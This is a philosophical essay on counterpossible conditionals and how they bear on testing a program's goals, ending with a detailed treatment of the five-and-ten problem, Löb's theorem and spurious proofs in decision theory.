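Arguments against vacuism usually begin with examples. Williamson discusses one from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, about whether sick children in the South American mountains would have cared if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle. Hobbes had tried to do this, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass, but mathematicians later proved it impossible.

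Most people would say it is true that children in the Andes would not have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle, and false that they would have. Nolan, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, and Franz Berto and Mark Jago have all used *impossible worlds*, which are ways things could not have been, to make sense of such judgements. If we add these worlds to the standard theory, we can still ask what happens in the worlds most like ours where the "if" part holds. In the closest world where Hobbes squares the circle, news of it doesn't reach the Andes, so the children there don't care.

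An impossible world can include one arithmetical falsehood without including everything that follows from it. So there can be a world where 29 is not a sum of two squares but is still prime, and the program still picks 29. In another, 29 is composite, the search finds a divisor and the program returns 0. If these are the closest worlds where each supposition holds, the counterfactual test gives the answers we wanted.

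Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can suppose a logical impossibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009), David Hume held that the impossible cannot be conceived, while Hegel called this a prejudice of logicians. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley agree with Hegel in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017). We can entertain both the truth and the falsity of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, even though one of the two is impossible.

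They also reject the suggestion that supposing 17 to be composite means supposing that the word "17" refers to some other number. We can ask what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, were false. Even if it is true, our question is about the hypothesis and not about how people use its name. Treating the supposition as one about words would also change the test of the program. If the numeral "29" had stood for 27, the user would have given the program a different pair of numbers, and we would be testing it on another input.

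One of Williamson's two replies to the nonvacuists is that mathematicians rely on counterpossibles whenever they prove something by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, p, then multiply together all the whole numbers up to p and add 1. The result would be prime, because dividing it by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Both "would" claims are sound mathematics, though their conclusions contradict each other. Williamson objects that impossible worlds where such reasoning fails would make some of these claims false.

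We can prove that 29 is prime in the same way. If it were composite, one of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would divide it. But if it were composite, none of them would divide it, since none of them does. This proof keeps the whole multiplication table fixed so that we reach a contradiction. When we test for the program's goal, we have to let part of the table change to avoid a contradiction. A nonvacuist can say that what we keep fixed depends on our purpose, as it does with ordinary counterfactuals. This seems fair, but it means that the goal test needs its own rule about what to keep fixed.

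Williamson's other reply explains why some counterpossibles seem false. He thinks that once people accept "if A were the case, B would be", they reject "if A were the case, B would not be" as a rule of thumb. The rule works whenever A is possible, as it nearly always is. When A is impossible, both conditionals may be true, and we accept whichever we consider first and wrongly reject the other.

This describes quite well what we do with the program. We imagine that 29 is composite, picture the search finding a divisor, and conclude that the program would not have picked 29. Then we imagine that 29 is not a sum of two squares, find no step in the program that involves squares, and conclude that it would still have picked 29. Williamson holds that both conclusions are true and that our mistake is to reject their opposites.

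But the order in which we reach the conclusions depends on the program's text, which has a step for divisors and none for squares. So a vacuist can agree that the program treats the two properties differently, though he cannot accept that the truth or falsity of these counterfactuals shows it.

Basing the test instead on which counterpossibles are *worth asserting* would make a program's goals depend on what speakers know and what listeners will infer, and they should not depend on either. Williamson holds that a counterpossible can be true without being something we may rely on. He accepts that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. But Andrew Wiles could not have used this to shorten his proof of the theorem, because he could not have known it before proving the theorem. And someone who says that Hobbes would have become Lord Chancellor if he had squared the circle says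 something true, but misleads listeners into thinking there was a political connection.

### Counterpossibles about what computers can decide

If Williamson is right about the rule of thumb, examples that merely seem false are weak evidence. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, looks for better evidence in the theory of computation. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm gives the right answer to every instance of it. Three problems that are not decidable are

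- the validity problem: is a given sentence of predicate logic (the logic of "all" and "some") true by logic alone?
- the halting problem: will a given program eventually stop on a given input?
- arithmetical truth: is a given sentence of arithmetic true?

Jenny argues that no algorithm could decide the validity problem, the halting problem or arithmetical truth, whatever the technology or the laws of nature, because an algorithm is an abstract object that either exists necessarily or not at all. So "if the validity problem were decidable" supposes something impossible. Jenny still holds it true that the halting problem would then be decidable too, and false that arithmetical truth would be.

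Both judgements rest on theorems. An *oracle* for the validity problem is an imaginary storage device containing the answer to every instance. A computer could use it to solve the halting problem, but not to decide which statements of arithmetic are true. In mathematical terms, the halting problem is *reducible* to the validity problem and arithmetical truth is not.

Textbooks often introduce reducibility with counterfactuals. Jenny quotes a 1958 textbook in which Martin Davis asks, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If every counterpossible were true, the answer for any undecidable problem P would be "everything". Every undecidable problem would then be reducible to every other, and reducibility would only separate decidable problems from undecidable ones.

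A vacuist can reply that mathematicians do not need the counterfactual, because they can define reducibility with oracles, and an oracle, a device that happens to contain all the right answers, is strange but not impossible. Jenny grants that the definition picks out the right pairs of problems. He answers that Hartley Rogers, who wrote the standard textbook of the 1960s and 1970s, expects readers to understand reducibility before he defines it that way, and uses a counterfactual to convey it. This shows that people learn the idea from impossible suppositions. It seems less clear that they could not have the idea if vacuism were true, since a sentence can help teach an idea whatever logicians decide about the sentence's truth.

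Jenny also shows that replacing an impossible supposition with a similar possible one can make a false conditional true. A *Zeus machine* takes a minute over its first step, half a minute over the second and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps in two minutes. We could replace "if A were decidable, B would be" with "if the laws of nature allowed a Zeus machine to settle A, they would allow one to settle B". The new conditional is true for some pairs of undecidable problems where the original is false, because a Zeus machine could settle both problems although neither is reducible to the other. Forcing our program's search to report a divisor also replaces an impossible supposition with a possible one, and it too answers a slightly different question.

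The most useful part of Jenny's account for the goal test is how he decides which impossible worlds are closest. Each of his worlds is, roughly, a collection of problems that would be decidable together, and our world is the smallest such collection. The closest world where the validity problem is decidable adds that problem and whatever is reducible to it, and nothing more. The halting problem is in this collection and arithmetical truth is not. Nobody has to judge by eye which worlds are similar, because the mathematics of reducibility supplies the order. (An outright contradiction still holds in none of these worlds, so Jenny agrees with the vacuists about suppositions of that kind.)

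This order doesn't help with 27 and 29, because it ranks worlds by which problems are decidable, and checking whether 29 is prime takes only a few divisions. To apply the goal test, we would need a similar order for worlds where those divisions have different results.

### Why some cicadas wait 13 years

Baron and colleagues discuss what would happen if particular primes were not prime. Some North American cicadas have a life cycle of 13 years and others of 17. One explanation is that these numbers are prime. Ecological conditions keep the life cycle between 12 and 18 years, and the explanation assumes that the cicadas' predators have cycles too. A 14-year cicada would coincide with predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, but a 13-year cicada only with those on cycles of 1 or 13.

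The numbers 13 and 17 are also sums of two squares (9 + 4 and 16 + 1), but this does not help explain the cicadas' cycles. The cicadas therefore raise the same difficulty as the program. We want to say that they would not have a 13-year cycle if 13 were not prime, but would still have one if 13 were not a sum of two squares.

To work out such a counterfactual, Baron and colleagues keep some facts fixed, change the one in the "if" part and trace the effects on everything else. They warn against keeping too much fixed. If we suppose that 5 + 7 is 13 but also keep it fixed that 5 + 7 is 12, then 12 is 13, so 0 is 1 and all numbers are equal. They compare this with asking what would have happened if John had worn his blue jacket to a photo shoot instead of his green one. Nobody would keep it fixed that he wore the green jacket and conclude that blue would have been green.

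To make 13 composite, they replace multiplication with multiplication\*, which is the same except that 2 times 6 is 13 instead of 12. They hold fixed that periods of years follow the numbers, so a 13-year cycle now coincides with the cycles of predators that appear every 2 or 6 years. Thirteen years is no longer the best cycle length, so the cicadas do not evolve it.

Other changes have no such effect. If 12 had 5 and 7 as extra factors, a 12-year cycle would be even worse, but 13-year cicadas would be unaffected. If 13 had 19 and 23 as factors, the cicadas would still have a 13-year cycle, because the ecological conditions rule out predators with cycles that long. So the method makes some of these counterpossibles true and others false, depending on details of the explanation.

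Only the link between the numbers and the cicadas' years stays fixed. If every other connection between mathematics and the physical world stayed fixed, a change to the numbers might alter the laws of physics so much that galaxies never formed, and there would be no cicadas.

We can apply the method to our program by supposing that 4 × 7 is 29 instead of 28, while holding fixed that the program multiplies correctly. The search then finds that 4 divides 29, and the program returns 0. We should not change the multiplication that the computer uses to calculate memory addresses, or the program may crash before it returns anything.

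Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that changing one product cannot be kept so tidy. Using multiplication\*:

1. 2 × 6 = 13, and 6 = 2 × 3, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 13.
2. But 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 3 = 12, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

So 12 would be 13. She adds that the change breaks the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, and calls the result "a doomsday attack on number theory".

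The derivation assumes that 2 × (2 × 3) and (2 × 2) × 3 are equal. This is a law of ordinary multiplication, but multiplication\* can break it, and then no contradiction follows. So Kasirzadeh has not shown that multiplication\* is inconsistent, only that Baron and colleagues were too optimistic in claiming that it preserves every theorem except those disrupted by changing the factors of 13. Changing only one entry in the multiplication table breaks a law that the rest of number theory uses all the time. To keep the law, we would have to change other entries as well.

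### Which impossible situation is closest?

If the laws of physics are deterministic, a similar problem arises about which possible worlds are closest. *Special-science counterfactuals* (List 2022) describes Lewis's suggestion that we allow a local breach of the laws, a "small miracle". To suppose that Alice stayed indoors, we might let a few of her neurons misfire and leave history up to that point unchanged. Changing one product in the multiplication table looks like a small miracle in arithmetic.

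But there are many ways to make 29 composite by changing one product. Suppose 7 × 11 were 29 instead of 77. Our program never tries divisors above 5, because in ordinary arithmetic it doesn't need to. It finds no divisors and picks 29 as before, so by this test, primality is a side effect.

Kasirzadeh suggests another rival supposition, that 13 is divisible only by 1. Then it is not prime, because a prime has two divisors. She argues that this situation may well be closer to ours, because it takes away one factor where Baron and colleagues add two. The cicadas would still have a 13-year cycle, since having fewer factors is, if anything, an advantage. The same change to 29 would make no difference to our program, which never checks whether a number divides itself.

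The sum of two squares is harder still, because it is connected to primality. Pierre de Fermat stated, and Leonhard Euler later proved, that an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 29 by 4 does leave 1. So if 29 is not a sum of two squares, we have to give up at least one of these:

- Fermat's theorem
- the remainder of 1
- the primality of 29

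The test supposes that 29 is not a sum of two squares. If we give up the theorem that every prime with remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares, 29 becomes an exception to it and the program still picks 29. If we keep the theorem and the remainder, 29 is not prime. The program may then reject it, in which case being a sum of two squares is a goal according to the test.

| What we suppose about 29 | What else we change | What the program returns | What the test implies |
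|---|---|---|---|
| Not prime | 4 × 7 is 29 | 0 | Primality is a goal |
| Not prime | 7 × 11 is 29 | 29 | Primality is a side effect |
| Not a sum of two squares | Fermat's theorem has an exception | 29 | Being a sum of two squares is a side effect |
| Not a sum of two squares | 29 is not prime, because 4 × 7 is 29 | 0 | Being a sum of two squares is a goal |

Baron and colleagues recommend keeping as much mathematics fixed as we can without a contradiction. If there is more than one way to do this, they would choose the one that interests us in the context. They can choose this way because they *assume* that primality explains the cicadas' life cycles and that the matching counterfactuals are true. They aim to work out what we would have to keep fixed for the counterfactuals to be true, and they leave it to others to justify keeping it fixed. Kasirzadeh suspects that they chose multiplication\*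 because it gives the answer they expected.

Someone trying to discover a program's goals needs a way to choose the impossible situation without knowing those goals. If she chooses to suppose that Fermat's theorem is false because she already believes that the program does not care about squares, the test cannot confirm her belief.

Kasirzadeh discusses a later proposal by Baron and colleagues that orders mathematical facts by dependence. Facts "upstream" of the supposition stay fixed, and only those "downstream" may change. She objects that her derivation of 12 = 13 uses only small numbers near the beginning of arithmetic, so the contradiction arises upstream.

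The order is also hard to establish for our two properties. By Fermat's theorem, we can prove that 29 is a sum of two squares from the fact that it is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which suggests that primality comes first. But Euler proved that an odd number above 1 is prime if it is a sum of two squares in only one way (counting 0 as a square) and the two squares have no common factor. The only such sum for 29 is 25 + 4, so we can prove that 29 is prime from facts about squares, which suggests the opposite order. Or we can prove each fact directly and conclude that neither depends on the other.

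The counterfactuals could also be read as claims about evidence. Vetter argues in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* that any counterpossible that is not trivially true is epistemic, meaning it concerns what we know or could find out. On this view, "if 29 were not prime" means something like "if it turned out that 29 is not prime", which is easy to understand because anyone can be wrong about arithmetic.

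It does not give a reliable test of goals, however, because the result for the same program depends on what the observer knows. Suppose an observer has forgotten whether 29 is prime but remembers Fermat's theorem and the remainder. If it turned out that 29 is not a sum of two squares, she would infer that it is not prime and expect the program to reject it, so being a sum of two squares passes the test for her. Another observer has already watched the program return 29. If it turned out that 29 is not prime, he would conclude that the program has a bug, not that it returned something else, so primality fails the test for him.

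Supposing that the program returns a different output raises the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by returning something other than what it does, and how this would affect other algorithms. They are not sure that these questions are even meaningful.

Whether the user would have got a prime if our program had picked 27 depends on what we keep fixed. If 27 is still 3 × 9, the program has returned a number that failed its check, and the user would not have got a prime. But it follows from the program's text that, given two numbers of this size, it returns only primes or 0. If we keep *that* fixed, then 27 must have passed the check, 3 × 9 is not 27, and the user would have got a prime. Picking 29 would then have made no difference to whether she got one.

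## The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 without making a logical error, because it proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

*5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, gives an informal version. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always picks the larger sum, so it infers that $5 is more than $10, and takes the $5. According to the entry, whether a given algorithm makes this mistake depends on what it can deduce about itself, so we need an actual program to be sure.

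The problem arose from a proposal by Vladimir Slepnev for an agent that chooses by proving things. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this much", and it then takes the action with the highest figure. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post by Slepnev, credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing the danger. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory.)

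In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein explains that the "if" in these sentences is the material conditional. If the agent takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get $1" is true, so the agent can prove it without contradicting itself. Fallenstein also describes an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that some other action pays more. This agent has the same weakness, and Demski and Garrabrant use a similar one in their example.

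### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant's example has one program for the agent and one for the universe, which returns the agent's payoff. In slightly different notation, they are:

```
Agent:
    for each x and y in {0, 5, 10}:
        look for a proof of
        (Agent = 5 → Universe = x) and (Agent = 10 → Universe = y)
    if any proof found has x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

Universe:
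    if Agent = 10, return 10
    if Agent = 5, return 5
```

"Agent = 5" means that the agent's program returns 5, and the arrow is the material conditional. Each program can refer to its own text and the other's by a standard programming trick called *quining*. The agent stops searching when it reaches a time limit.

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 pays more. Since the $5 does not pay more, we would expect the proof search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

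### Löb's theorem

The search succeeds because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, explains that so many of the institute's papers cite it because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, or so nearly everyone believes. So for any sentence P, it seems safe to say "if P has a proof, then P is true". We might expect Peano arithmetic to prove this about every P. Löb's theorem says that it does so only when it can also prove P itself. If □P means "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic", the theorem is:

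If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb’s theorem with the Riemann hypothesis. If Peano arithmetic proved "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

The Open Logic Project's logic textbook introduces the theorem through a joke argument similar to its proof. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then if X is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed that X is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, Santa Claus exists. That conditional is X itself, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

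Löb's proof replaces "is true" with "has a proof", which Peano arithmetic can express. It assumes that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, and goes like this:

1. There is a sentence S that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". (A result called the Diagonal Lemma supplies sentences that refer to themselves in this way.)
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then "if S has a proof, then P" has one too. Peano arithmetic can also check the proof of S, so it proves that S has a proof. Putting these together gives a proof of P.
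3. So if S has a proof, P has a proof. By the assumption, P is then true. So if S has a proof, then P.
4. That is what S says, so we have proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, step 3 gives us P.

Unlike the joke, this argument needs the assumption in step 3, and there is no such assumption for Santa Claus.

### Why the agent takes the $5

Let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0". The first half is plainly true. The second half looks false, since the universe's program pays 10 for returning 10. Demski and Garrabrant's argument shows that P has a proof:

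1. Suppose P has a proof, and that the agent has time to find it.
2. In this proof x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent finds a proof with x > y.
3. By the agent's program, it returns 5.
4. By the universe's program, the universe returns 5. So the first half of P is true.
5. Since the agent returns 5, it does not return 10. The second half of P is a material conditional whose "if" part is false, so it is true as well.
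6. So if P has a proof, P is true.

Steps 2 to 5 rely only on the source code of the two programs, so they can be carried out in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □P → P and, by Löb's theorem, P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true only because the agent takes the $5. If it took the $10, the universe would return 10, and the second half of P would be false. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof *spurious*. They call the corresponding mistake in other kinds of reasoning a *spurious counterfactual*, meaning a conclusion about an untaken action that rests only on the fact that the agent doesn't take it. The wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* stresses that such a conclusion is self-fulfilling. The agent can prove its low estimate of an action only because that estimate stops it from taking the action.

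Step 1 assumes that the agent has time to find the proof, but Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length. Critch proves a version for limited searches. Let P(k) be the sentence P about an agent that checks proofs of up to k characters. Roughly, if Peano arithmetic proves for every k that P(k) is true whenever P(k) has a proof within that limit, then it also proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. The agent takes the $5 if k is above the threshold, and takes the $10 if it has too little time to prove anything.

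Such a loop can get started even though the proof of P relies on the agent's finding a proof of P. Critch describes two copies of a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. If their time limit is high enough, both find a proof and cooperate, rather than waiting for each other until time runs out. He reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw face the question of what the programs would do got it wrong at first, as he did.

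The post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the agent's first rule amounts to taking the $5 if it can prove that it will take the $5. Any such proof also proves that it will not take the $10, which implies that if it takes the $10, it gets $0, or any other sum. Put this way, the rule is clearly bad, because a proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it.

### Why more thought does not help

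More time cannot correct the error, because every agent with a limit above Critch's threshold takes the $5, while an agent with less time might have taken the $10. The agent also will not find a proof that P is false, because P is true and a sound system does not prove false statements.

The agent can prove the correct statement about the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $10", directly from the universe's program. It can also prove "if I take the $10, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing". The three statements are consistent, and together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10. But its program responds only to proofs in which the $5 pays more, so proving the correct payoffs, $5 for taking the $5 and $10 for taking the $10, has no effect on what it does.

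People also make strange predictions about actions they won't take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the $10 and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. She might conclude that she would have to be blind to do so. This prediction does her no harm because she takes the $10 anyway, whereas the agent's absurd prediction is about the option it ought to take.

An agent that learns from experience instead of proofs can have the same problem, because if it never takes the $10, it never sees the result of taking it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) finds this problem in an agent that uses a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a market in which traders bet on them. In the paper's example, one trader starts with most of the money and makes bets conditional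 on the agent's action. Its bets about the $5 are accurate, but its bets about the $10 make the $10 look worse than the $5. The agent therefore takes the $5, and the bets about the $10 are called off. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

Garrabrant's example shows that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the $5, not that most do. He chose the trader to cause trouble. When a reader asked whether such a rich trader was representative, another replied that researchers often study the worst case because these markets are hard to analyse precisely. The example works without Löb's theorem or a material conditional, since it requires only that the agent learn nothing about actions it doesn't take. Garrabrant therefore considers making the agent try each action now and then.

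### An agent that accepts any proof about its options

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly in their program, which has the agent take the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 otherwise. Nothing else favours the $5, so if we swapped the two actions, the spurious proof would lead the agent to take the $10.

A fairer agent accepts any proof about what its actions pay, then takes the action that pays more. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it searches short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the universe's program is only two lines long and the correct payoffs follow almost immediately.

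But this works only because the universe is simple. Slepnev's post describes a program that does a long calculation before it pays out the larger sum. A legitimate proof has to include the steps of that calculation. A spurious proof for the smaller sum can leave them out, because it doesn't depend on what the program does when the agent takes the larger one. As the calculation gets longer, the legitimate proof grows while the spurious one stays about the same length, so at some point the agent finds the spurious proof first.

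In Slepnev's own example, the agent gets a proof from a second program instead of searching for one itself. It checks that the proof is valid and acts on it. Löb's theorem guarantees that the second program can find a valid proof that the worse action is best. Someone who chooses which valid proofs the agent sees can therefore make it choose badly, even if it checks every step.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when the fairer kind of agent goes wrong if it knows the order of its own search. For each action in turn, his agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and uses an imaginary device to check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It records the first payoff that passes for each action, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

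The Löbian argument has to get from "a spurious proof exists" to "the agent will find it before an honest one", and this step fails if the agent doesn't know the search order. Benson-Tilsen points out that the step cannot always work. If it did, the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, which would contradict the proof that it takes the $5.

He proves that the payoff recorded for an action is always either the true one or the first one on the list. If the agent can prove that it will not take an action, every payoff for that action passes, so it records the first. In the five-and-ten problem, it follows from his theorem that, ties aside, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is lower than both

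- 5, the true payoff of the $5, and
- the first payoff it tries for the $5.

An agent that tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5 therefore takes the $5. An agent that tries 10 first for both takes the $10. The two agents face the same universe and the same money, and differ only in the order in which they try the numbers.

### Does the agent take the $5 for the money?

We now apply the counterfactual test to Demski and Garrabrant's original agent. They give payoffs of 5 and 10, but their programs also determine what happens with other payoffs. Suppose taking the $5 pays u and taking the $10 pays v, where each is 0, 5 or 10. The payoffs could differ from the face values if a bill were forged, for example, or if a collector would pay extra for it. We change u and v in the universe's program and keep the agent's method the same, with plenty of time to search.

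If u is 5 or 10, the spurious proof works as before. The sentence "if I take the $5, I get u, and if I take the $10, I get nothing" becomes true once the agent acts on a proof of it. No step of the proof involves v, so the agent takes the $5 whatever the value of v.

If u is 0, there is no such proof. Any proof that leads the agent to take the $5 must conclude that the $5 pays more than the $10, so x must be at least 5. The agent would act on the proof, take the $5 and get nothing, so the proof's conclusion would be false. That is impossible if Peano arithmetic is sound, so the agent finds no such proof and takes the $10, again whatever v is.

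| | The $10 pays 0 | The $10 pays 5 | The $10 pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The $5 pays 0** | Takes the $10, gets 0 | Takes the $10, gets 5 | Takes the $10, gets 10 |
| **The $5 pays 5** | Takes the $5, gets 5 | Takes the $5, gets 5 | Takes the $5, gets 5 |
| **The $5 pays 10** | Takes the $5, gets 10 | Takes the $5, gets 10 | Takes the $5, gets 10 |

The agent does as well as possible in eight of the nine cases. It loses money only when the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10, the case that gives the problem its name. Someone who watched it in the other eight could easily mistake it for a competent money-maximiser.

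The choice depends on what the $5 pays, not on what the $10 pays. If the $10 paid a million, the agent would still take the $5. Benson-Tilsen notes that the true payoff of an action his agent rejects may be arbitrarily large, so his agent can behave the same way. Demski and Garrabrant's agent considers only payoffs of 0, 5 and 10. Raising the payoff of the $5 from 5 to 7 would make it take the $10 instead, because no true sentence on its list would describe the new payoff.

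In each of these cases, we ask what the same method does when the universe's program is different, and we can work out the answer without supposing a logical impossibility. Strictly, changing the universe also changes the agent, since the agent's program refers to the universe's text. Benson-Tilsen avoids this by making the universe an input.

In the prevention version of the test, we ask whether the agent would still take the $5 if doing so paid nothing. It would not, so under this version getting the money is a goal. In the guarantee version, we ask whether the agent would still take the $5 if it were sure to get $5 either way. It would, so under this version getting the money is a side effect.

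In the original problem, the agent is sure of at least $5 whichever bill it takes, yet it takes the $5 and gives up another $5. The guarantee version's result is therefore not just an accident of both bills paying the same, which leaves an agent that wants money no reason to avoid the $5. The two versions agree for an agent that acts on the real difference in value between its options, but they disagree here because this agent's choice depends on the payoff of only one option.

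Ward and colleagues' first definition also gives different answers for the two sets of payoffs. It counts an outcome as a goal if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action at least as good as the one chosen. With the universe's payoffs, taking the $10 is already better without a guarantee, so a guarantee explains nothing about the choice. With the payoffs in the agent's proof, taking the $5 is worth 5 and taking the $10 is worth 0. Guaranteeing the $5 would make the two actions equal, so the money is a goal.

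### No goal, a mistaken belief or a partial goal

One possible verdict is that the agent does not act for money. This verdict requires using the universe's payoffs and the guarantee version of the test. It is also supported by Bennett's condition that no single simple mechanism explains all of a system's goal-seeking, since a program that took the $5 whenever the $5 paid 5 or 10, and otherwise took the $10, would match the agent in all nine cases without proving anything. But the verdict doesn't explain why the agent gives up the $5 when the $5 pays nothing.

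Another verdict is that the agent wants money but has a false belief about how to get it, like Alice when she waters plastic plants. This fits the program, which compares two sums and takes the action with the larger one. The verdict requires us to treat "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as the agent's belief about what *would* happen. We also need a reason to choose that sentence over "if I take the $10, I get $10", which the agent can also prove. The obvious reason is that only the first leads it to act.

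But the agent's case differs from Alice's. She falsely believes that the plants are real, and she would stop watering them if we told her the truth. The agent's sentence is true in the sense of "if" that its program uses. The agent can already prove what the $10 pays, so we have nothing to tell it. Even if we guaranteed it $5 either way, it would still prove that taking the $10 pays nothing. Its belief is false only if we translate its conditional into one that the program doesn't contain.

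A third possibility is that money is a partial goal, in that the agent acts for the money it gets from the $5 and ignores the money it could get from the $10. This matches the table and needs no assumption about beliefs, but it requires an account of goals on which an agent can want an outcome from one action and be indifferent to the same outcome from another. A man who sells his bicycle to the first person who makes an offer, without asking what others would pay, still sells it for money, but he would not sell it if he were going to get the money anyway. The agent would take the $5 even then, so in terms of Kamm's distinction the payment looks more like a condition of its choice than a goal.

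A partial goal describes the agent's behaviour best, but adds little to the table. Such a description can also be fragile. In a simple universe, the agent that searches short proofs first proves the true payoffs and takes whichever bill pays more, so it passes both versions of the test. If we add a long calculation before the $10 pays out, the agent may find a spurious proof first and ignore that payoff. By the behavioural test, it would then have lost its goal of getting money because the universe's program became slower.

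An agent can also choose correctly for reasons unrelated to why its choice is better. Slepnev's post notes that if the option behind the long calculation yielded 0, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

### Is the material conditional to blame?

A natural objection is that the agent never considers what would happen if it took the $10. It proves a material conditional and then treats it as a counterfactual. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the problem arises only from this substitution. He expects that almost any other design would avoid the problem, and concludes that a theory of counterfactuals deserves little credit for avoiding it.

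This diagnosis of Demski and Garrabrant's program seems right, and it counts against the claim that the agent has a false belief. If a material conditional isn't a belief about what would happen, the agent has no belief, true or false, about what would happen if it took the $10.

Fallenstein's note shows more precisely that the material conditional causes trouble when an agent compares the action it takes with one it doesn't take. An agent that takes an action only if it proves that the action pays at least 7 avoids this trouble. If it proved this about the $5, it would take the $5 and get 5, which would make the conclusion false, so a sound agent never proves it. The "if" part of the sentence it acts on is always true, because it describes the action the agent really takes.

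The objection is less convincing as an account of the whole problem. The linear logic post's author replied that an agent using conditional probabilities can also fail. To work out how likely an outcome is if it takes the $10, the agent divides the probability of taking the $10 and getting that outcome by the probability of taking the $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it has to divide 0 by 0, so the expected value of taking the $10 is undefined. The reader granted that the problem was broader than he had realised, though he still thought only particular systems were vulnerable. Garrabrant's market, which also has no material conditionals, can go wrong too.

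The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing functional decision theory, asks why an agent considering an option has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, when it could instead suppose that it is *the kind of agent* who chooses that option. Such agents are possible, so the supposition is too. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent who takes the $10 gets $10, so the agent correctly ranks that option above taking the $5.

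Benson-Tilsen considers a similar change to his own agent. It could search for proofs about what any policy that takes the $10 would earn, rather than what it would earn itself. It would then evaluate both options correctly. He does not adopt the change, because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves in their surroundings. Such an agent has to work out what else would be different if its *own* program returned 10, and it may not be able to infer that from a fact about some other program that returns 10.

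## Attempts to repair the agent's reasoning about its other options

The agent in the five-and-ten problem compares the bill it takes with the bill it leaves, and it goes wrong because nothing in its program keeps its conclusions about the second bill sensible. A counterfactual test of what the agent took the $5 for needs the same comparison, because it depends on what the agent would have got from the $10, or what it thought it would get. A repair that let the agent reason properly about the $10 might therefore make the test reliable too.

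### Probabilities instead of proofs

Instead of proving things about the $10, an agent can calculate how likely each result is *given that* it takes the $10. But if the agent is certain it will take the $5, this calculation divides 0 by 0. The certainty is hard to avoid because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own program should also be certain of what the program returns.

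People often reply that an agent can't be sure its hardware will work, so it should leave some probability for every action. Conditioning on an action then no longer means dividing by zero, but the result may be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but the damage would have many other bad consequences, and the agent would count these against the right path.

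Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10 and being damaged subtracts 1,000. The agent goes right only when it is damaged, so it expects −990 from going right. It therefore goes left every time, and damage remains the only thing that could make it go right.

The arithmetic is correct, and an observer who saw the agent on the right path would have good reason to suspect a fault. But the agent mistakenly treats its own choice as evidence about its circuits, even though going left does nothing to protect them.

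A goal test that uses these estimates repeats the mistake. If we guaranteed the agent intact circuits on the right path, going right would be worth 10, which is better than 5. Then, by Ward and colleagues' first definition, keeping its circuits intact is one of the agent's goals in going left. Their result about diagrams rules this out, because arrows run from the ray to the damage and from the ray to the choice, but none runs from the choice to the damage. Correcting the test therefore requires a causal model, which the probabilities alone do not provide.

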